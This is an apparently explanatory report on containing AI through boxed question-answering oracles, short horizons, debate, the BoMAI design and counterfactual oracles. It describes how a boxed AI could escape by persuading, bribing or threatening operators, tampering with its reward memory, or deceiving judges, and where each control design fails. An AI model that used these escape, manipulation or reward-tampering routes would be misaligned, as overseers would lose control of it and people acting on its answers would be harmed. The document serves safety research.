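# Short-horizon oracles and adversarial AI pairs: how they are meant to contain an AI, and where they fail

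## What a question-answering AI is and why its horizon matters

In AI safety research, an oracle is an artificial intelligence whose only permitted action is to answer questions. It moves no machinery and runs nothing on outside computers. People put a question to it, read the answer and decide for themselves what to do. Researchers took up the idea as a way of getting useful work out of systems that may come to outstrip their makers, and whose goals nobody knows how to verify. (Computer scientists also use the word for an imaginary black box that solves a mathematical problem instantly, which is a different thing.)

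Most proposals put the oracle in a box, which means isolating the AI so that it can affect the world only through a chosen output channel, such as a screen of text. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work, notes that people sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as one subject. They are separable, because "oracle" describes what an AI is for, not how it is isolated. Designers usually add a limit on how long each interaction lasts and a rule for scoring the answers. This report calls the channel, time limit and scoring rule around a model a "wrapper", though the term is not standard. Designers want the wrapper to keep the model safe whatever the model's goals turn out to be.

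### Where the idea came from

LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was already defending the idea, with some reserve, in a mailing-list exchange of December 2005. In *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom (2005) argued that an oracle's goal looks easier to specify than the goal of remaking the world as humanity would wish. He suggested, as an example, the goal of finding the most accurate answer within five seconds, using only specified circuits and information sources, and printing it on ten pages. Michael Wilson, whose message he was answering, had objected that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it reshape the world through the asker. Bostrom's reply dealt mostly with who should have the right to ask and did not resolve this objection, which persists.

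The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals, contrary to what people often suppose. In a passage reproduced in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15*, he wrote that such a system must decide what to learn, how to direct its thinking and which of countless possible responses to give, all of which is goal-directed work. He added in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a powerful optimiser with alien values is frightening even if its only goal is to answer questions.

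A longer academic treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), reviewed methods of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow design presents considerable difficulties. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compared the oracle with the "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which pursues long-range objectives by itself. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 15*, he held that each type could more or less imitate the others, so they differ as approaches to control but hardly at all in what they could ultimately do. He also thought that an oracle might be useful even if its goals were not those of its owners, which is what the proposals for short-horizon oracles try to achieve.

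In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), Armstrong gave a reason to build a boxed oracle rather than an autonomous AI with good goals, and it does not depend on optimism about boxes. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would have to write its own values into it. They could all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately, which is a far shorter specification. But agreeing on this specification does not tell anyone how to train an oracle that meets it.

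### Why a perfect box is not enough

Even if the engineering is flawless, with no network connection, no stray radio signals and a single text channel, the AI can still affect the world through its answers, because people read them and act on them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) lists social manipulation, pretended benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that nudge events towards the AI's release without mentioning it. Armstrong also describes two less direct routes. The oracle might supply a brilliant technology with a hidden flaw, or the economy might come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

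How readily people would give way is hard to measure. The evidence in these papers comes from role-play in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played the gatekeeper, with $10 for anyone who kept him in. Armstrong reports that Yudkowsky talked his way out in three of five games. Five informal games with small stakes show that a gatekeeper can be persuaded, but they provide very little evidence of how often this would happen. An AI more persuasive than a human player might also succeed more often.

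Armstrong and O'Rourke get round the measurement problem by assuming the worst. They treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, on the ground that a design that is safe in the hardest case gives assurance in the easier ones. They then write its situation as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical form for problems of choice: a set of states, the actions open in each state, and the rewards that follow. (A reward is a number that a scoring system gives an agent for what it has done.) This particular process contains a single choice. Someone has just asked a question, and the oracle picks one output from the set

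{o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}.

The outputs o₁ to oₙ lead to an ordinary end state. The output e leads to release, by whatever chain of persuasion or side effects, and release pays more than anything else. Writing R for the reward that an output eventually brings,

R(e) > R(oᵢ) for every i from 1 to n,

so an oracle that maximises reward chooses e. The quality of the box never enters the argument, because e is one more answer sent down the permitted channel.

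The one-line derivation depends on two premises: some available output, e, would bring about the AI's release, and release would earn it the most reward. The second premise can hold even for a machine rewarded only for answering well. More computing power or a say in which questions people ask would raise its score, and control of the scoring system would raise it most. It also seems very hard to rule out the first premise by showing that no text of a given length would bring about release, at least when that length is generous.

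The model makes e a certainty. Real manipulation can fail, but an oracle may still do better by attempting it even when success is unlikely. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and 100 for release. If the oracle has to give a wrong answer to attempt release, its expected reward from the attempt is 100p, where p is the chance of success, so it does better by trying whenever p is above 1 in 100. If a correct answer can carry the manipulation just as well, the oracle loses no reward when an attempt fails, so any chance of success is enough.

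In this model, a designer can change either the list of outputs or the reward. An oracle that must choose from a few pre-approved answers may not have e among its options. Some designs reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. Others confine an agent together with its operator and end its rewards when the door opens, so that it gains no reward from being released.

### Three things that people call myopia

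To change what an agent gains from being released, designers must specify when its reward stops, and they use episodes to do this. An episode is a bounded stretch of interaction, such as one question and its answer or an afternoon's session, after which the agent can earn no further reward for that stretch. The agent's horizon is how far ahead it takes consequences into account.

A long horizon is dangerous in an AI whose goals nobody trusts because the AI can gain by being patient. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle with a stake in many successive questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together lead to its escape. They therefore call it crucial that an oracle that chooses from a list be rewarded only for its next output. The Cold Takes blog essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* makes a similar point about deception. A system that seeks power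 only over the next few hours has no reason to behave well now in the hope of more power later, but it may still seek power within those hours. A short horizon therefore helps with the release problem only if release earns the AI no reward within the episode.

Writers usually call a short horizon "myopia", but they use the word for at least three properties that don't always occur together. A forecasting oracle shows the differences.

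- Reward limited in time is a property of the scoring rule: the operators score the forecaster on Friday's share price and on nothing that happens after Friday.
- Indifference to anything outside the episode is a property of the AI's goals: offered a chance to spoil this week's forecast and so make next week's easier, the forecaster turns it down.
- Blindness to the effects of one's own answer is a property of how the AI chooses: the forecaster knows that publication would move the price, and still reports the price it expects if nobody reads the forecast.

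Designers directly control the scoring rule, but not the goals the system learns. In *Open Problems in Myopia*, Hubinger and a co-author distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, and argue that the training might produce the cognition but does not guarantee it. They use "reward" for what the training environment gives the agent and "utility" for what the agent is internally trying to maximise. A system can receive short-term reward throughout training while its utility depends on something years away.

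The test case is a button that adds 1 to the agent's reward in the current episode and subtracts 10 in the next. An agent that adds up reward over many episodes doesn't press it, while an agent that ignores later episodes should. Not pressing stands in for deception, because both give up reward now for more reward later, so the designers want an agent that presses the button.

Even the indifferent agent may refrain, however. Suppose it faces the same choice in every episode and knows that its earlier selves reasoned just as it does. Its own choice is then evidence of what its predecessor chose. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, so it gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, and it ends up with 0. It therefore does better by refraining, even though it doesn't care about the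 future. Whether a trained network would ever reason this way is an open question, but the example weakens the claim that a short horizon determines behaviour by itself.

An AI can be indifferent to what happens after its horizon without being blind to the effects of its own answers. For example, a forecaster that cares about nothing beyond Friday can still gain by manipulating its readers, if its prediction of a crash frightens investors into selling by Thursday.

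### An opponent as able as the AI

A wrapper can reduce what an AI stands to gain from a bad answer. But somebody must still tell good answers from bad ones to assign the reward, and that gets harder as the questions move past what people can check. Cold Takes borrows an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has to hire an adult to run it, using interviews or work trials that the child devises. Some applicants want to help, some want only to please, and some want to steal. The child cannot assess a business plan, but perhaps the child can have the applicants criticise one another, and then see who is best by verifying only basic factual claims.

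Armstrong had proposed a simpler related method, which is to ask several differently built oracles that cannot communicate the same question and compare their answers. A lie then works only if all of them happen to tell the same one. Debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge, goes further by letting each see the other's case and rewarding the winner.

People hope that using one AI to criticise another will scale beyond human expertise, because the critic can improve along with the system it criticises. A stronger model may hide its errors better, but an equally strong opponent is better at finding them. The judge's work need not grow at the same rate, since confirming a flaw is often much easier than discovering it. A programmer who would never have found the faulty line in a long program can usually see the fault once a colleague points it out. The hope is reasonable,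 but this example does not prove it, because not every dispute comes down to a single line and an inexpert judge may well prefer the more persuasive side.

### What has to be true for this to work

Wrappers need a box that the AI cannot escape. In 2026 several AI agents gained access to the internet in the course of cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, so containment failures are no longer hypothetical. Wrappers also need a reward that the AI cannot tamper with, and a short horizon does not protect against tampering that raises the reward quickly. Hubinger's extreme example is an agent that maximises its overseer's approval at each step and so has an incentive to alter the overseer's brain chemistry. Finally, the model's goals have to match the horizon on which its designers trained it. Otherwise, the model may behave well during short episodes as part of a long-term strategy, which the wrapper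 was supposed to make pointless.

Judges add another difficulty, because they must be open to information without being open to manipulation. Hubinger and a co-author adapt an example from Richard Ngo in which an AI plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it and approve the plan, but one who doesn't read it is less able to predict how the novel will affect everyone else.

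Finally, the opposing AIs must not cooperate. Armstrong expected his separated oracles to be driven to the truth, especially if their motives differed and none knew the others'. Two copies of one model, trained on the same data, would start out far from meeting those conditions.

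## A boxed agent whose rewards end when the door opens

An AI has a reason to talk its way out of a box only if release brings it more reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that gets no extra reward from release, because the rewards for each episode stop when the door of its room opens. They call the agent BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, and prove theorems about its behavior after a long period of learning. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2020. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) keeps the theorems and specifies the agent's starting beliefs in full.

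BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from experience which actions bring high reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI, Hutter's earlier theoretical model of a general reinforcement learner, would eventually seek power over the world to control its own reward. They call BoMAI "unambitious" because, if the design works, nothing it could cause outside the room would raise its reward.

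### The room, the operator and the door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator inside. At each step it prints a short text on a screen, and the operator answers with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator wants to leave early, he presses a button, and the door opens only after the computer has filled in every remaining step with a reward of 0 and an empty reply. When an operator starts the next episode, the door locks again.

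The safety argument depends on the order of these events. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise the reward of the current episode. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then the computer has recorded all the rewards for that episode. A plan to gain power outside therefore adds nothing to the reward it maximises, even if the plan is certain to succeed. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's model, by contrast, the output e was attractive because release gave more reward than anything else.

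Cohen and colleagues put an operator in the room to score tasks that need a human judge, such as proposing a research agenda, not to act as a guard. An automatic scorer could replace the operator in simpler tasks.

The room has to be sealed because a message that got out during an episode could affect the outside world in a way that raised the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues sketch a suitable room and estimate that a nation or a large company could afford it. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves). He types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer erases its memory and explosives destroy the setup. Cohen and colleagues also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, but a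 human body stops only about one every few years.

In an online post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen (2019) invited objections to an early version of the design and paid prizes for the best ones. One commenter objected to the plan for the room, arguing that a channel can be proved impossible only under some model of physics, and that a superintelligent AI may know better physics than its makers. Cohen accepted this but thought it very unlikely that one person and a computer, with a limited supply of energy, could operate a channel that nobody had discovered.

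### How BoMAI plans and when it asks for help

BoMAI starts with a very large set of world-models. Each is a program that takes the history and BoMAI's next action, and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. BoMAI assigns each program a prior probability and revises it by Bayes' rule, so models that gave higher probability to what happened become more probable. At the start of each episode, BoMAI picks the most probable model and plans with that one alone.

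Write m for the number of steps in an episode, counted from 0, and r(i, j) for the reward at step j of episode i. The value of a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) from step j onwards is

V(π) = E[ r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1) ],

where E is the average over everything the chosen model predicts if BoMAI follows π, given the history so far. BoMAI follows the policy with the highest value. The sum stops at the last step of the episode, so rewards in episode i+1 cannot affect the choice. The designers write this limit straight into the algorithm and do not rely on training to produce it.

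The definition also deals with the agent that refrains from pressing a button because its choice is evidence of what its earlier selves chose. A commenter on Cohen's post asked whether BoMAI in one episode could tacitly bargain with itself in the next. Cohen answered that it couldn't, because BoMAI assumes its choices affect the world only through the actions it takes.

An agent that always followed its current best plan might never find a better one, so reinforcement learners also have to explore. Exploration can be dangerous. Cohen said that an agent driven by its own curiosity would have to try killing everyone to check whether that raised its reward. BoMAI instead explores by handing whole episodes to a human mentor, a second person who chooses the actions while BoMAI learns from the results.

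Before each episode, BoMAI calculates its expected information gain, IG. This measures how far it expects its beliefs about the world and about the mentor's habits to shift if the mentor takes over. The probability that the mentor does so is

p = min{1, η × IG},

where η is a positive constant. Suppose BoMAI is evenly divided between two hypotheses, and an episode with the mentor would settle which is right. The expected gain is 1 bit, so with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over with probability 0.5. When BoMAI is 99.9% sure of one hypothesis, it has at most about 0.011 bits left to gain and the probability falls below 0.006.

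### What the theorems establish

The results about BoMAI's ability assume only that its prior gives nonzero probability to the true world-model and to the mentor's true policy. From this, Cohen and colleagues first prove that exploration fades, meaning that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite. Each episode reduces BoMAI's uncertainty by an expected amount of at least p × IG, and because p never exceeds η × IG, that amount is at least p²/η. BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty, so the expected reductions cannot add up to more than it started with.

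The resulting limit on the sum of p² is

η × (uncertainty in the prior) ÷ (prior probability of the true world-model × prior probability of the mentor's true policy).

This limit is finite but may be enormous. If both prior probabilities are one in a million, the division alone multiplies the limit by a trillion. BoMAI may also never stop calling the mentor. If p fell in proportion to 1/i^0.6, the squares would have a finite sum, but BoMAI would call the mentor about 600 times in the first million episodes, and the total would keep growing without limit. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once BoMAI performs well enough, which gives up the guarantee of further improvement.

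They next prove that BoMAI's predictions approach the truth, both for the actions the mentor would take and for BoMAI's own. BoMAI's reward per episode therefore comes to match or exceed the mentor's, apart from a shortfall that shrinks toward zero. Suppose the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most 0.1. BoMAI chose its policy because the model rated it at least as highly as the mentor's, so its true value can be at most 0.2 lower. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor, because people don't learn everything their observations could teach them, but they present this as speculation.

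The safety theorem needs another assumption and a penalty on memory. It shows that, with a strong enough penalty, BoMAI will probably, from some point on, plan only with "benign" world-models. Roughly, a world-model is benign if the quantity it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in the same episode caused.

### When reward is a number in the computer's memory

In a causal diagram of the sealed room, with arrows running from causes to effects, no path leads from BoMAI's actions through the outside world and back to a reward in the same episode. Safety still needs its own theorem because BoMAI plans with a world-model it has to learn, and that model may not match the diagram.

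BoMAI cannot learn from experience which of two models of its reward is right. In one model, the reward is the number the operator enters, and in the other, it is the number that ends up in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever altered the memory, the two numbers have always been equal, so both models have predicted every past reward equally well. They make different predictions about a plan BoMAI has never tried, which is to trick the operator so that, after he leaves, he starts a process that changes the memory.

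Suppose honest work earns 7 points in a ten-step episode, while the trick earns only 2 before the operator leaves. Both models predict 7 for the work. The first predicts 2 for the trick, but the second predicts 10 because it counts the altered memory. If the second model is more probable, BoMAI tries the trick. It may gain nothing, but the operator has still left and started the process. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a causal diagram with good properties does not guarantee an agent that behaves well.

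### A penalty on memory, and the assumption it needs

Past data cannot separate the two models, so the prior has to. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine, a simple formal model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine has a short working tape of ℓ cells. Between episodes, it can also use an unlimited tape but cannot output observations or rewards. A model's prior probability is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies the probability by β, and a smaller β penalizes memory more heavily. The journal version also counts the machine's internal states as memory, treating a doubling of the states as one more cell.

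A model of the first kind can stop simulating the outside world while the door is shut, since nothing out there can affect the episode, and catch up afterwards on the unlimited tape. To output a reward during the episode, the tampering model must compute on the short tape what the operator would do after leaving and how that would change the memory. If this takes 100 extra cells and β is 0.1, the tampering model starts out 10¹⁰⁰ times less probable than the first kind. Ordinary experience doesn't change this ratio, because both models predict that experience equally well.

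The theorem depends on the Space Requirements Assumption, which is that any world-model that predicts accurately enough and is not benign uses more memory during an episode than the true world-model does. If β is small enough, then with probability close to 1, the model that BoMAI plans with will eventually use no more memory than the true one. It will also eventually predict accurately. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign.

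If the assumption were false, the penalty could do harm. When β is very small, the choice between equally accurate models depends mainly on how much memory they need, so the penalty would favor a dangerous model that needed less memory than the honest one.

Commenters on Cohen's post raised a related worry about the early version of the design, which penalised computing time instead of memory. The operator sets rewards partly by imagining what would happen later, so a model of the operator may have to forecast outside events, and a dangerous model could reuse that forecast. Cohen accepted that some of the computation might overlap, but he doubted that the operator would imagine everything an accurate model of later events has to include.

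Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence, which they treat as preliminary, that larger environments take more memory to model. In September 2019 they took ten environments from a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of small simulated control tasks, and measured the size of each by the number of variables that describe its state. For each environment, they looked at the neural-network agents that scored above the median and chose the one that used the least memory, judged by the width of its widest hidden layer. That width was 8 for a pendulum with 3 state variables, 64 for a lunar lander with 8, and 400 for a two-legged walker with 24.

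The relationship is loose. A harder course for the same walker also has 24 variables, but the agent chosen for it had a width of 1,600, so a task's difficulty seems to matter as well as its size. A network can also choose actions well without containing a model of its environment, whereas the assumption is that it takes more memory to model a system together with its surroundings than to model the system alone. Cohen and colleagues propose testing roughly this as the next step, and found no existing data for it.

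### What could happen before BoMAI becomes safe

The safety theorem puts no limit on how long BoMAI takes to settle on benign models, and a single episode before then could be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument that BoMAI will be safe during this period. They expect it to learn early, perhaps while the mentor is in charge, that opening the door ends its rewards. Because BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, they think it will learn this well before it knows enough to form elaborate plans for that world. The argument is plausible, but it depends on BoMAI learning the two things in that order.

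In the discussion under Cohen's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned what the penalty added to a result about BoMAI's behavior in the limit. He argued that a misleading model loses probability each time BoMAI acts on it and the prediction fails, so it can mislead BoMAI only a finite number of times, with or without the penalty. Cohen replied that he wanted BoMAI to reject dangerous models without first trying their plans. This is a better aim, since a plan to tamper with the computer may do its damage on the first attempt. Christiano was not convinced that the design achieved it, because things other than the computer's memory could cause similar trouble.

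Another commenter, Wei Dai, won the largest prize for an objection about BoMAI's world-models. Some of these are programs that simulate whole universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in one of them. These beings could discover that part of their universe controls the program's output, and use that part to predict BoMAI's observations accurately for a long time. Once their program had become the most probable model, they could change its predictions to make BoMAI print something that manipulated the operator.

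Wei Dai argued that such a roundabout program could beat one that simply predicts well because it might be shorter, and the prior favoured short programs. He compared it with a program for a robot stranded on a planet that has to reach another star. A program listing the solution to every problem on the way would be very long. A general intelligence with the goal of reaching the star could be shorter, and would find the solutions itself.

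Cohen replied that beings who run a good prediction method inside a simulated universe must be slower than the method alone, so a penalty on computing time would rank them lower. Wei Dai answered that a penalty mild enough to let BoMAI consider useful models might be too mild to cancel the advantage of a shorter program. Cohen also thought it helped that BoMAI plans with only one model. Many simulated civilisations, each with a small share of the probability, could together sway an agent that averaged over its models, but to sway BoMAI, one of them would have to rank first on its own. Christiano doubted that this made much difference. He also pointed out a flaw in how the early version applied its time penalty. Cohen then estimated a chance of perhaps one in five that such beings would dominate that version at some point, which he conceded was very high.

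The later penalty on memory does not obviously solve this problem. Simulated beings could do their thinking between episodes, on the unlimited tape, and keep only a compact predictor on the short one. The theorem still holds, because beings whose predictions fail lose probability, and the Space Requirements Assumption excludes dangerous models whose predictions stay accurate. But the beings whose predictions fail may do serious harm before they lose probability, and the leaderboard comparison provides no evidence about dangerous models that stay accurate.

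A model can also steer BoMAI through false predictions that BoMAI never tests. One commenter described a model that correctly predicts the reward for one chosen action and for anything the mentor might do, but falsely predicts zero for everything else. BoMAI then never tries the other actions, so it never discovers the error. Cohen replied that his assumption excluded such a model if it chose the action for its effects outside the room, and that the model counted as benign if it chose the action for any other reason.

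### Convincing answers and correct ones

Even if BoMAI settles on a benign model, it still maximises a score that the operator must give before leaving the room. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this rewards a convincing solution. It rewards a correct one only to the extent that the operator can recognise it.

Wei Dai illustrated the problem with a medical question. The operator describes his symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. In a ten-step episode with a maximum reward of 1 per step, BoMAI receives at most 3 if it tells him the truth and he leaves after the third step, because the remaining steps give no reward. If it advises him to stay, it can receive up to 10. Even if he is unimpressed and gives only 0.4 per step, it receives 4. Telling him the truth could bring a higher reward only if his average reward for staying were below 0.3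 per step.

A different reward rule removes part of this incentive. Wei Dai suggested letting the operator enter one total reward at any time, and Cohen agreed that a single reward could end the episode. BoMAI would then gain nothing by keeping the operator in the room. It would still gain by telling him whatever he rates most highly, which may be that he is perfectly well. Cohen replied more broadly that BoMAI can be asked only for things that an operator can score without leaving. Without leaving, an operator can judge whether an answer to a hard question sounds plausible, but not whether it is true.

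Some tasks avoid the difficulty because a machine can check the result. Cohen's post gives the example of an automatic laboratory that reads BoMAI's text as the recipe for a protein, makes the protein, measures what it does and sets the reward accordingly. But the laboratory would have to be inside the box, and Cohen noted that this makes the box's seal even more important.

For questions that need a human judge, Cohen and colleagues rely on trial and error. They regard a deceived operator as a failure that people can survive and learn from. A cancer researcher could ask BoMAI for a proposal, test it outside and, if it failed, learn more about why. In the next episode, the researcher could ask for the best argument against a new proposal. Cohen and colleagues expect operators to become better judges this way, an idea they borrow from debate.

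Wei Dai objected that the criticism would also be whatever sounded best, so the operator would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on. If every claim had ten plausible objections, three rounds would leave a thousand lines of argument to follow, and each reply would need its own episode. Christiano's more practical objection was that people who relied on answers that merely looked good would soon fall behind others with less restricted AI advisers.

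Cohen described an alternative he had considered earlier but left out of the paper. After reading BoMAI's answer, and before leaving, the operator predicts the answer to a randomly chosen question, such as whether a certain chemical will suppress a certain protein. People later check the prediction against the facts, and BoMAI's reward depends on how well the operator did. This rewards BoMAI for information that helps someone make correct predictions. The scoring rule must be designed carefully, because otherwise BoMAI could advise the operator to predict that nothing will work, which is usually true of proposed treatments. Because the reward would depend on facts collected after the door has opened, Cohen required BoMAI's models to treat those facts as independent of its answer.

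### Manipulating the operator

BoMAI may find it easier to get a high score by manipulating its operator than by doing good work. One commenter on Cohen's post argued that it would therefore never solve a problem harder than manipulation. Cohen agreed, but expected manipulation to be harder than most tasks. If it turned out to be easy, he would add a monitor who watched the operator and could cancel the episode's rewards if they saw anything suspicious.

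The same commenter thought this would make matters worse. In his view, BoMAI is safe mainly because manipulating the operator is the easiest way to get maximum reward, so an operator who is hard to manipulate gives it more reason to look for a way out of the box. Cohen disagreed. He said BoMAI is safe because it has no goal outside the room, and that this is true only if the box is secure. They disagree because the commenter did not trust the box. An operator who is hard to manipulate does no harm if the box is secure, but if the box has a flaw, such an operator makes BoMAI more likely to look for it.

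A manipulated operator can also carry the effects outside when the episode ends. Wei Dai worried less about hypnosis than about BoMAI persuading the operator to adopt a world view that made him generous with rewards. The operator might then spread that world view to other people. Wei Dai put the probability above 0.9 that BoMAI's best strategy would be something like this if episodes and answers were long enough. Cohen thought a catastrophe was unlikely, because BoMAI would have no reason to make the ideas spread or to help the operator gain power. Wei Dai replied that the risk would grow if the designers kept blocking forms of manipulation, because BoMAI would switch to a new one each time, and one of them might be catastrophic by accident. Keeping answers short would reduce this danger but would also limit what BoMAI could explain.

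BoMAI could also make threats. It might demand maximum reward and warn that otherwise something terrible will happen outside. Because it is indifferent to the outside world, it would have no reason to call off the threat after getting the reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this more serious than deception, but not extremely dangerous. They argue that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so he can defeat the threat by doing nothing. They add that an existential catastrophe is probably not the most credible threat it could make. Doing nothing works if the operator knows what he must not do, but it is a weaker defence if BoMAI has led him to take a harmful step without realising it, which they also mention as a possibility.

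### An algorithm that nobody can run

No computer could run BoMAI as Cohen and colleagues define it. To be sure that its world-models include the true one, BoMAI has to consider simulations of the entire world along with a vast number of alternatives. Planning would also be impossible. If each message has 100 characters drawn from a 30-symbol alphabet, there are about 10¹⁴⁸ possible messages at each step. A ten-step episode has more than 10¹⁴⁰⁰ possible message sequences, not counting the operator's replies.

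Cohen and colleagues answer that theory often comes first. They compare BoMAI with minimax, the exhaustive method for playing a game perfectly. Pure minimax is useless for chess, but it came before practical programs such as AlphaZero. Cohen expected a usable version of BoMAI to replace the exhaustive search with something like the sampling methods that game programs use. He recognised that researchers would have to check whether each shortcut preserved the safety result. Simulation on this scale also raises a moral problem, because some of the simulated beings might suffer. When a commenter asked how BoMAI would avoid this, Cohen replied that it wouldn't unless someone added a feature to prevent it.

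## Answers no one reads and answers limited to a few bits

BoMAI's operator reads each answer before scoring it, so BoMAI gains from any answer that impresses him. Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed two oracles that deal with manipulation in other ways. Their counterfactual oracle earns a reward only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer. People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer before scoring it, but the oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe.

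### How an oracle can learn from answers that nobody reads

An oracle that always shut down without a reward before anyone saw its answer would have no incentive to manipulate people or to answer correctly. The counterfactual oracle keeps the early shutdown and adds an occasional test of accuracy.

Suppose an investor asks for a company's share price in three months, and the oracle outputs a number. A random draw then decides whether anyone reads it. In, say, 99 cases out of 100, the oracle shuts down at once with a reward of 0, and the investor reads the number afterwards. In the remaining case, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure event, nobody reads the number. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, gets the real price from a source chosen in advance and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

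The oracle has to answer without knowing whether the draw will lead to an erasure. Writing something that would persuade the investor to release it doesn't raise its expected reward, because she either never reads the message or reads it after the oracle has received its 0. An accurate number does, because the answer might be erased and scored. The investor therefore gets a forecast that the oracle made to score well in case of an erasure, even though no erasure took place.

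Write E for the erasure event, I_E for a number that is 1 when an erasure happens and 0 when it doesn't, F for the quantity in question and o for the oracle's answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. This is a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports its true belief, which here means the average of F over everything the forecaster considers possible. Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Suppose a share will be worth 0 with probability 0.6 and 100 with probability 0.4, so its expected value is 40. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and price, a forecast of 40 loses 48 on average and a forecast of 0 loses only 40, so the oracle would report 0.

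Squaring the distance fixes this. Write μ for the expected value of F. Under the score −(F − o)², the expected score is

−(variance of F) − (μ − o)²,

where the variance measures how widely F spreads around μ. If the answer can't affect F, the oracle can do nothing about the variance, and it brings the other term to zero by answering μ.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also give a general recipe. Any smooth, strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere) yields the proper scoring rule

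S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where g′ is the slope of g. The expected score is the height, at μ, of the straight line that touches the curve at o. A convex curve never dips below such a line, so the height is greatest when the line touches the curve at μ itself.

If people read the answer, a proper scoring rule is not enough, because the answer could change F. An oracle might forecast a bankruptcy that its own forecast brings about. Writing 𝔼 for expected value, the oracle's expected reward is

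P(E) × 𝔼(S(F, o) | E),

and it cannot change P(E), the probability of an erasure. Nobody reads o during an erasure, so F doesn't depend on it, and 𝔼(F | E, o) = 𝔼(F | E). The best answer is therefore

o = 𝔼(F | E),

the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast.

The oracle can give more than a single number as its answer. The automatic system can add up the scores for many questions in one erasure. The investor can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. The system then scores the stated probability against 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, using an increasing function g. An oracle that states the true probability o has an expected score of g(o), which is highest for the most likely outcome.

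Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, reached a similar conclusion without a scoring formula. They draw the oracle's situation as a causal diagram. They prove that, after removing arrows that carry information the agent has no use for, the agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from that thing to its reward. An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world and the world affects its reward, so the oracle has a reason and a way to interfere. When people read a counterfactual oracle's answer, the reward is always 0 and no arrow leads to the reward. When the automatic system scores the answer, the oracle would still gain by changing the world, but no arrow leads from its answer to the world.

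This analysis holds only if the influences that the diagram leaves out are also absent in reality. Everitt and colleagues warn that a diagram may only approximate the real situation. They mention a demonstration in which the right sequence of moves made the game Super Mario run arbitrary code.

### Twenty-six fictional companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke ran a small experiment to show how published forecasts differ from hidden ones. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When an erasure hid the forecast, company number i earned 26 − i, so these base profits ran from 25 down to 0. When the public saw the forecast, investors and consumers reacted to it, and the profit became

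0.7 × base profit + 0.6 × prediction.

The network learned only from erasures. During training, its mean squared error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones.

For example, if a company's base profit is 6, a fully trained network predicts 6, which is what the company would earn if nobody saw the forecast. Once the public has seen it, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. In general, a network that predicts the base profit is off by 0.3 times that profit. The square of the base profit averages 212.5 over the 26 companies, so the remaining mean squared error should be 0.3² × 212.5, or about 19.1.

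The experiment confirms that a network trained only on erasures learns to predict 𝔼(F | E). It doesn't test whether the design prevents manipulation, because a network this simple could not have planned any.

The gap between 6 and 7.8 also underlies an objection to the whole approach. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) argues that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what they believe after reading it, the oracle has described a world where no one reads the answer instead of the real one. The paper recommends forecasts that stay correct after people have read them, though several forecasts may pass that test.

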